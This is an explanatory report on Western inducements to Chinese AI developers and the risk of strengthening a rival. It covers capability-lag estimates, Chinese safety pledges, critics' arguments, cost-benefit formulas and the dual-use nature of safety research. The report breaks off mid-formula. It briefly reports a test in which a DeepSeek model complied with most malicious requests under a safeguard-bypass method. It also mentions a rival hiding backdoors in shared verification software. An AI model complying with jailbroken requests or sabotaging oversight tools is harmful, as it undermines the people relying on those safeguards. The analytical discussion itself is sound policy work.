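# Western inducements to Chinese AI developers and the risk of strengthening a rival

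## Chinese AI developers and what the West could offer them

Several Chinese companies train AI models that come close to the best American ones, and publish many of them for anyone to download. Some researchers and policy analysts in the United States and Europe want these companies to make safety commitments, which are public promises to test their models, disclose the results or limit what they release, because of severe risks such as large-scale cyberattacks. Western governments cannot order a Chinese company to do this, so one proposal is to offer something in return, such as joint research, permission to buy advanced chips or a seat at an international summit. Critics reply that helping a Chinese developer also helps China, the main competitor of the United States in AI.

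### The developers

Five companies matter most here. DeepSeek is a start-up that became famous in January 2025 with a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and backs Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. The fifth is Xiaomi, better known for its phones. Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also train large models.

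Relations between these firms and Washington are poor. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it controlled goods or technology. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Beijing called the charge groundless.

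Most of these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. After publishing them, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and a user with modest skill can often remove the model's trained refusals. A safety commitment from such a developer therefore has to cover mainly what it does before release.

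### The size of the lead

Analysts usually measure the American lead by finding the American model that scored about the same as a given Chinese model and counting the months between their release dates, so the result depends on which tests they use.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and uses it to compare open-weight models with closed ones. This only roughly compares China with the United States, although Chinese firms made the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, and the error margins of the two scores overlap.

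CAISI uses a method from exam scoring. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then finds when the American frontier reached the Chinese model's current ability. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times higher.

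Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also a government body, tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its staff gave models 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks. The newest cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's list of studies, *Open-weight models*.

| Evaluator and date | Model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
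| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
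| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In CAISI's tests, it matched an OpenAI model from December 2025 overall and an Anthropic model from February 2026 on cyber, which puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber.

Estimates of the gap differ partly because some rely on public tests and others on private ones. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI put it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI measured 90% for V4 Pro and 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests from admittedly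 imperfect data that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding in the rankings of Arena, a model-comparison site. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied mainly on that result, which it set against earlier estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A week later the two government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which found K3 behind the best American models. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to write an exploit for the software inside the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what code the target runs. The best American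 models achieved it in about 20 attempts. The institutes tested only cyber capabilities and did not estimate the lag in months.

A fair working estimate of the gap is six months, give or take two, but it could change quickly. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. However, AISI warned that open-weight models had yet to reproduce the large jump that two American models made in April. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it does not settle whether the gap is narrowing or widening.

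### What Chinese firms have already promised

The UK government's announcement named Zhipu among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. The list on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) grew later, so this count applies only to the summit itself. The signatories promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

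The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, published the second set, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by attacking them (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and do safety research, as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* and Singer describe.

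The wording of the Chinese commitments often follows the Seoul text closely. According to Singer, the main difference is that the Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company does when a model crosses one, while the Chinese text has more on data security and specifically addresses open-source releases. A company can therefore honour the Chinese commitments in full without ever naming a level of risk at which it would stop.

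In July 2025 a group of Chinese institutions led by CAICT, a state research academy, launched an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The text, reposted by the security news site Secrss, adds international cooperation and the prevention of misuse in "frontier fields". It also mentions "realistic" risk baselines that each company defines for itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from this round. It also found that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had yet fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

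Newer pledges concern AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* mentions that thirteen Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments under the AIIA. In November 2026, twenty founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, only some of which deal with security and oversight. Others deal with making agents work together and getting them into factories and shops.

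CAICT, which sits under the industry ministry, helped lead the AIIA commitments, the 2025 framework and the November convention. Singer points out that industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. A Western offer to a Chinese company may therefore also have to satisfy a ministry.

### What counts as an inducement

An inducement here means a benefit offered to a developer on condition that it makes or keeps a safety commitment. A benefit offered without that condition is a concession. A sanction is a harm that a government imposes or threatens to punish or change conduct. In ordinary trade, the buyer pays the price and does not have to promise the seller anything about safety.

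The Entity List shows how the same act can fall under different headings. Chinese participants at the 2026 World AI Conference described removal from the list as the goodwill signal they most wanted, cheap for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The listing is a sanction. Taking a company off the list as a gesture would be a concession. If Washington instead agreed to remove Z.ai once it had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test its models against them, that would be an inducement. (This is an illustration, not a pending offer.)

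A benefit delivered all at once can reward a company for making a commitment, but it gives the company no further reason to keep that commitment. The company does have such a reason if the benefit arrives in instalments or the giver can take it back.

People mostly discuss three kinds of offer. The first is scientific exchange, which means sharing safety methods or tools, or running joint safety experiments. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, used AISI's model-testing software, Inspect, to evaluate Chinese and foreign models for severe risks. This wasn't an inducement, because anyone can use Inspect for free. Joint testing would be an inducement if AISI offered it only to companies willing to publish their results.

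Market access covers permission to sell in Western markets and to buy from them, including permission to buy advanced chips and use closed American models. Removal from the Entity List, on the terms just described, is an example.

Recognition is the standing a company or government gains when others treat it as responsible. Zhipu gained some in Seoul, where its name appeared beside those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Beijing evidently cares about recognition. When the heads of three American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily compared their plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

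These kinds of inducement overlap. Delisting, for example, would open a market and also show respect, which is presumably why Chinese participants ask for it.

### Who can offer what

A lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI can share its safety research, invite Chinese colleagues to workshops and, where the law allows, sell access to its models, but it cannot issue an export licence. An industry body has less to offer. It can admit Chinese developers as members, let them help write common standards, and perhaps give them a channel for reporting incidents. These are mostly forms of recognition, with some scientific exchange.

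Governments control the other inducements. They decide on export licences and the Entity List, invite companies to summits, and run the public testing institutes and official talks, such as the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to continue. This split makes it harder to design an offer, because the labs have the technical contacts and can move fast, but governments control what Chinese developers ask for most.

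### The dispute

Supporters of inducements argue that dangerous models do harm across borders, and that promises by American companies alone leave out much of frontier AI development. They say that because American and Chinese developers are only months apart, each is tempted to skimp on testing for fear that the other will get ahead, so common safety norms justify offering inducements. Some of the Chinese participants Asia Society heard from go further and claim that US limits on computing power undermine safety by leaving labs with less of it for testing.

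Critics answer that almost anything worth offering also makes the recipient more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who favour some cooperation, also warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that it could "differentially advance" a rival, improving its position relative to the leader's. Those who agree with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world" consider a voluntary promise too little in return for that risk, and they expect Congress to think so too.

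## What it means to strengthen a rival

An inducement has to benefit the developer to work, so critics need to show more than that a Chinese company would benefit. A fairly exact version of their charge is that an offer strengthens a rival if it causes the Chinese state to gain more AI capability, relative to the United States, than it otherwise would have.

### Which gains count

A developer makes an absolute gain when its models improve, and a relative gain when they improve compared with someone else's. If American and Chinese researchers jointly find a training method that moves both sides ahead by a month, both gain in absolute terms and the American lead stays the same. If only the Chinese side can use the method, the lead shrinks by a month, which is an example of differential advancement.

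Absolute gains still matter for some dangers. A model that can break into hospital networks threatens hospitals even if an American developer has a better one. But a critic who objects to a joint advance for this reason must also object to similar American research. Bucknall and colleagues make this point about dual-use research, which advances both safety and capability. They note that the danger may be a reason for a country not to do the research even alone.

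A company's gain counts under the definition only as far as it reaches the state. An offer could, for example, help Xiaomi sell more phones without giving anything to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

The last condition is that the offer must cause the gain. For example, an offer to share the Inspect software would add nothing, because it is already free. A licence to buy chips adds only the computing power that a company could not have obtained otherwise.

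### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks that a country runs when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety research:

- The work could advance the global frontier of AI capability, including harmful capability, because methods that make a model safer sometimes also make it more useful.
- It could advance the rival differentially, through the results themselves or through the knowledge and resources that the rival gets in order to take part.
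- It could expose sensitive information. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's power grid, for example, may require details of how that grid works.
- It could give the rival an opening for harmful acts, such as planting a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Cooperation could advance the AI frontier, which is an absolute gain, or help a rival advance more than the United States, which is a relative one. Exposed secrets and sabotage could hurt the United States even if no Chinese model improved, so an estimate of the US lead in months would not include these harms. Bucknall and colleagues listed the risks of cooperation but did not assess its benefits, and whether an exchange is worthwhile depends on both.

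### The critics' argument

The case against inducements has five premises:

1. The offer has value to the Chinese developer.
2. That value turns into AI capability.
3. The developer's capability serves the Chinese state.
4. A smaller American lead makes the world more dangerous.
5. The safety gained does not make up for that danger.

If all five claims hold for an offer, the West should not make it. Defending an offer requires refuting only one of them, and that claim may be different for chips than for a summit seat.

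Chris McGuire makes the fullest published version of this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire worked on US-China AI policy in President Biden's National Security Council and wrote the piece before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. He argues that the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up, that a smaller gap would let it threaten the United States, and that nobody could verify an agreement. He wants talks that cover only safety, together with much tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to bargain seriously.

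### From a benefit to a capability

Hardly anyone disputes that the offers have value. McGuire's evidence is the official AI dialogue of 2024, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing, by his account, sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This shows what Beijing wanted, but not that it gets what it wants through talks, since the complaints did not end the controls.

Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) warns against trusting the instinct to cooperate with Beijing on critical technology, and opens with a 2006 agreement that brought an American nuclear reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, to China. The comparison fits less well when the offer is a method for testing whether an AI model will help build a weapon, because such a method, unlike a reactor design, does not show how to build the technology itself.

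Whether an inducement's value to a developer turns into capability therefore depends on what is offered. The link is most direct for chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's catching up that Washington can control. Safety research is harder to classify because it is frequently dual-use, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out. Recognition could help only indirectly, for instance by reassuring a company's foreign customers, and a critic would have to show that the extra revenue pays for capability.

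Exchange can also benefit the side that offers it, and an assessment of the risk should count the benefits to both sides. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. This helped developers everywhere, including American ones. Bucknall and colleagues, who describe the case, also say that such joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry.

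### From the company to the military

Among the critics, Anthropic makes the most specific claim about military use. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), reports that the PLA already buys commercial Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview finds and combines software flaws on its own, and the paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it.

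Anthropic's claim about military procurement warrants caution because Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for stricter controls on them. Procurement also shows only that the military uses a company's models, not that the company built them for the military or that they work well in the field. The US government's allegations of military ties at Alibaba and Z.ai remain disputed.

The critics' argument depends less on a company's intentions than it might seem to, because critics do not have to prove collusion. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA can download and adapt its models with or without the company's approval.

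Open weights also weaken the argument because the Pentagon and American companies can download the same files. When a Chinese developer publishes a better model, part of the gain spreads to everyone. The rest stays in China, in the company's chips, its engineers' know-how and any models it does not publish. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models private. If that continues, more of each gain will stay in China.

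It is also unclear how quickly a better model strengthens an army. Anthropic expects a government to put a new capability into the field within weeks. In *The Race to What?*, a newsletter essay critical of the race with China, Bauschard (2026) replies that drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and organised military units. Anthropic's estimate is plausible for hacking, where the product is software, but much less so for drones. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise, that the Chinese military can use what Chinese companies make and that parts of the military already do. We cannot tell from it how much military power an extra month of progress at a company such as Moonshot would add.

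### Whether a smaller lead is more dangerous

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies coordinate, and then have democratic governments seek as much agreement as possible with authoritarian ones. In the same essay, he warns that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, a view that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shares.

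Amodei gives two reasons in the passage, which Bauschard quotes. He expects projects associated with the Communist Party to run alignment risks, meaning that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. He says American companies are carefully preventing these risks. Even if the Party's projects avoided such accidents, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on an earlier essay, from January, in which he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

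This claim is about a Chinese lead, and an inducement that cut the American lead from six months to five would not create one. Critics need a further argument to show that the lost month matters, and Amodei's essay contains one. As Bauschard summarises it, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. On this view, American developers can use their lead to work on safety, and an inducement that shortens the lead by a month leaves them a month less for that work.

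Anthropic argues that close competition would push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Supporters of inducements share this worry, but Anthropic proposes to address it with a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which it believes would also make Chinese experts and officials easier to engage on safety.

The counterargument is that a race to keep the lead is itself dangerous. Bauschard agrees that the United States needs to keep pace with China, but asks what it should lead in, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. He also cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that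 can do most intellectual work as well as people, and Chinese leaders would want to act before the American advantage became permanent. An essay from the Future of Life Institute goes further, describing pre-emptive military action by China and Russia as likely.

Another version of the reply uses the security dilemma from international relations, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms in turn. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring this and so helping to create the danger he fears. There are signs of such suspicion in Beijing. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that even safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with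 China* (2026).

The situation both sides describe has never occurred, so neither has data on how leaders would behave in it. But their arguments mostly concern leads of different sizes. The fear of a pre-emptive strike is about an overwhelming American advantage that Beijing expects to last. That makes it a serious objection to McGuire's plan to triple the lead, but a much weaker reason to give up one month of a roughly six-month lead. In that case, the point about time for safety seems stronger.

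Some of the disagreement also comes from the assumption that the first country to build something like AGI wins outright. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes this assumption to many American policymakers and think tanks. If it were true, even a few weeks could matter enormously, but a month would matter far less if AI spreads more like earlier technologies.

### Whether the safety gained is enough

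Many critics think a Chinese promise would be worth little because nobody could check whether China kept it. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments.

Chinese developers may also see little reason to slow down. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that they have limited computing power and believe AI is still far from rapidly improving itself. They are trying to move faster to close the gap.

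Sacks was talking about an agreement to slow development, which would indeed be hard to verify because training happens inside private data centres. Other commitments are easier to check. If a company promises to publish its safety tests, anyone can see whether it does. If it also releases the weights, outsiders can rerun the tests on the published model. They still cannot see what the company found before release or what it keeps in-house.

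The record so far is thin. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had done so for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Korea Times cites a later count by Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, in which 5 of 10 leading developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year. The two counts cover different sets of companies, so they do not establish a trend. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

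Critics read these figures as evidence that Chinese developers do not take safety seriously. The figures also show a lot of room for improvement. Paying a company to publish tests it already publishes would achieve nothing, but about half of the leading developers were not publishing any.

Some objections would apply even if an offer worked and conceded little. The Korea Times supports talks but opposes any package deal because it believes existential risks should not become bargaining chips. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) prefers a threat to an inducement. He argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to restrict trade until both sides agree to slow down. McGuire also relies on pressure, but he hopes a large American lead will get Beijing to negotiate.

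### A worked example

A simple formula can combine several of these considerations. Suppose an offer speeds up Chinese developers by *g* months. They could have obtained a share *c* of that speed-up anyway, and what flows back speeds up American developers by *b* months. Then:

Lead lost = *g*(1 − *c*) − *b*

In one hypothetical offer, a Western institute shares a testing protocol, most of which Chinese developers could have put together from published work. In another, Washington lets a Chinese company buy advanced chips, most of which it could not have got elsewhere.

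| Offer | *g* | *c* | *b* | Lead lost | Break-even value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing protocol | 1 month | 0.8 | 0.1 month | 0.1 month | 2 percentage points |
| Chip access | 3 months | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 months | About 0.08 percentage points |

For the protocol, 1 × 0.2 gives 0.2 months, and subtracting the 0.1 that flows back leaves 0.1 months. For the chips, 3 × 0.8 gives 2.4 months, and nothing flows back.

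Now suppose that either offer would secure the same safety commitment, with a 10% chance of cutting the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 points. Dividing this by the months of lead lost gives each offer's break-even point, shown in the last column of the table. If each lost month adds more than that to the risk of catastrophe, the offer does more harm than good.

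These thresholds are easier to judge for the whole lead. If the lead is six months and every month counts the same, sharing the protocol is a bad deal only if losing the entire lead would add more than 12 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Supplying the chips is a bad deal if losing the lead would add more than half a point. Someone who thinks it would add 3 points, a substantial worry, should share the protocol and withhold the chips.

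The result is sensitive to the inputs, especially *c*. If the company could get 80% of the benefit of the chips from other suppliers, the American lead would shrink by 0.6 months instead of 2.4. If the protocol brought back 0.2 months instead of 0.1, the lead would not shrink at all, and with anything more it would grow.

The formula treats a company's gain as the state's gain, although only part of it may reach the military. It leaves out leaked secrets and sabotage. It also counts every month equally, although the last month of a lead may matter more than the eighteenth. If the warnings about pre-emption are right, extending a very large lead could even add to the danger.

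Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and because models increasingly help build their successors. If so, a one-off figure of 2.4 months understates how much the chips would strengthen a rival over time. The benefit a rival gets from a testing protocol would probably not compound in this way.

On the safety side, the single figure of 10% has to cover whether the company keeps its promise, whether anyone would notice if it didn't, and whether the giver could then withdraw the benefit. The formula also largely leaves out recognition. An invitation to a summit has a *g* close to zero, so it appears to do almost no harm. Critics who dislike giving Beijing that standing are worried about a political effect, which months of lead do not measure.

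## Scientific exchange on AI safety

In the worked example, sharing a testing protocol shortened the American lead by only a tenth of a month. Sharing other safety knowledge may shorten it more, because some methods make a model more capable as well as safer.

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable in general, a side effect that AI researchers call a capabilities externality. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explains that a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure either by making it safer without changing its other abilities or by making it more capable in general. For example, a system that understands the world better causes fewer accidental side effects, but it is also better at other tasks. The paper recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects both safety and general capability, and avoid work that raises general capability.

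### How safety research can add capability

RAND describes three ways this happens. The most direct is when the same method makes a model both safer and more useful, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Because RLHF works for whatever the raters prefer, RAND notes that a developer could use it to instil respect for freedom or loyalty to Communist Party ideology.

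RLHF can make a model worse in some ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports that making an assistant more harmless may make it less helpful, and that RLHF can make a model's answers less varied. American labs also have little left to give away, since the basic method is public and Chinese developers already use it. A lab could still strengthen them by sharing unpublished details, such as how it trains its raters.

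Safety tests can also be used to train the dangerous abilities they measure. To find out whether a model could help hackers, evaluators write tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. A developer could train a model to hack by having it attempt the same tasks thousands of times and rewarding each success. RAND mentions this danger but gives no example of anyone doing it.

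Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators often use special techniques to get the best performance from a model, and that these can be useful outside the test. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A developer who wants a dangerous capability can also use a test score as a target. One partial solution is to share the results and keep the tasks private, as CAISI does with PortBench. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early prototypes of secure systems that let one party run a test without exposing the test data.

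The third way is through basic science. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model compute, partly to provide evidence that a system is safe. According to RAND, discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient architectures, or basic model designs. These designs help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese companies under export controls, but are no safer than the old ones.

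### The H3 case

RAND does not name the architectures it has in mind, but H3 fits the description. Fu, Dao and colleagues built it with the help of interpretability research (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022).

Most language models are transformers. They use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of what it has read. At step *i* it computes a new summary *xᵢ* from the previous summary and the new input *uᵢ*:

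*xᵢ* = **A***xᵢ*₋₁ + **B***uᵢ*

**A** and **B** are grids of numbers, usually learned in training. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were worse at language than transformers.

Interpretability researchers had a possible explanation. Olsson and colleagues had argued that transformers learn from a prompt mostly by finding an earlier point in the text and recalling what came after it. Fu and colleagues tested whether state space models could do this. In one test, a model read pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1" and then the letter "a", and had to answer "2". A small attention model got every answer right, while two existing state space models scored 86% and 78%. In a second test, where models had to recall what had followed a special marker, the same two state space models scored 36% and 7%.

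Fu and colleagues then designed the H3 layer to add the missing ability. One part stores the most recent words in order, so it can detect when a particular word has just appeared. Another part can keep what came next through the rest of the text. The layer multiplies this stored information by the current input, which lets it compare words from different places. H3 scored 99.8% on the first test and 100% on the second.

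The gains were smaller on ordinary web text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A transformer scored 20.6, the better of the two older state space models scored 24.0, and H3 scored 21.0. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6, but a hybrid that used the older layer scored 19.8, so the new layer contributed little to the improvement. The H3 hybrids had a clearer advantage in speed and could generate text 2.4 times faster than transformers.

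It is debatable how much credit safety research deserves for this. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, lists H3 among the clear cases in which interpretability led to improvements. But *Zoology* (2023), a later study of efficient language models, traces work on this kind of recall back to 1969, and researchers had tested neural networks on versions of the letter-and-number task long before H3. Interpretability's contribution was a reason to think that the task mattered for language models. The largest H3 model also had only 2.7 billion parameters. H3 shows that safety research can lead to a better architecture, but not that it has advanced frontier AI.

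A critic could reply that nobody can predict which finding will matter. Christopher Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, similarly says that the company does not consider any area of research safe to publish across the board, and weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities. A joint project with Chinese researchers would need at least as much care.

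### Four areas of joint work

Some kinds of safety research carry less risk than others. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas on the four risks described in the previous section:

| Area | Advances AI capability worldwide | Advances the rival relative to the leader | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
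| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made about an AI system. If a company says it trained a model on a certain dataset or used a certain amount of computing power, a verification method would confirm or refute that. An evaluation instead looks for something new, such as whether the model can write malware. Two rivals can agree in advance to verify only certain facts. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution.

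Verifying compliance can create security risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may also learn how its owner guards it. A rival that helps write the verification software could hide a backdoor in it and use that later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for when to stop training a dangerous model or a common form for reporting AI accidents. They mostly record what both sides already know, so a rival learns little from them. The main risk is political, because countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese firms have done this in telecommunications, but that such cases are the exception.

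Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Some of it, such as a common program for running tests, is fairly harmless. A shared computing cluster is riskier, because researchers could use it to train a dangerous model as easily as to study a safe one, though the partners would have some chance of noticing this since they would all use the same machines.

The risk of cooperating on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, depends heavily on the subject. Testing whether a model invents facts reveals few secrets, but testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon requires expert knowledge that neither government wants to share. Joint testing may also give a rival access to the models and the systems that run them.

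Cooperation on verification and protocols is safer because the partners can limit it to shared knowledge. Cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations is more likely to give a rival something it can use elsewhere, such as computing power or a technique for getting better performance from a model.

The ratings are the judgement of the researchers, who did not measure how much any past project had helped a rival and did not assess benefits. They don't think countries should avoid the two riskier areas altogether. The categories are also broad, so a joint test for biased answers may well be safer than a joint design for a verification chip.

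The safest things to share with a Chinese developer may also be the least valuable to it. If a protocol contains only what both sides already know, the developer has little reason to promise anything in return. Access to a computing cluster would be a much better incentive, but it would also do more to strengthen a rival. Work on protocols and verification may still be worth doing because both governments would need it for any agreement, but it would be cooperation for mutual benefit, with no safety commitment given in exchange.

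### The "better brakes" objection

An exchange that gives away no capability might still backfire. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, and says they could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An army that distrusts an AI system may keep it away from important decisions. If the system becomes somewhat more reliable, the army may start to use it, and a remaining fault could then cause a crisis. RAND also worries about large accidents in civilian systems that spread beyond China, and about China becoming a stronger competitor because its AI works better.

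This is a form of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, it usually cancels only part of the benefit. In a 2022 working paper, Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled how it might work in AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit.

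Each developer in the model faces a tradeoff between safety and performance. By accepting more risk, it can build a more capable system, which brings greater rewards if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough lets it keep the same performance at lower risk, but it can instead keep the old level of risk and get more performance, which is tempting if a rival is about to do the same.

A much simpler version, with one developer and no rival, shows the mechanism. Let *p* be performance, and suppose that each unit of it adds *k* to the probability of disaster. The total risk is then *kp*. If the developer earns *p* when all goes well and nothing after a disaster, its expected reward is:

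*p*(1 − *kp*)

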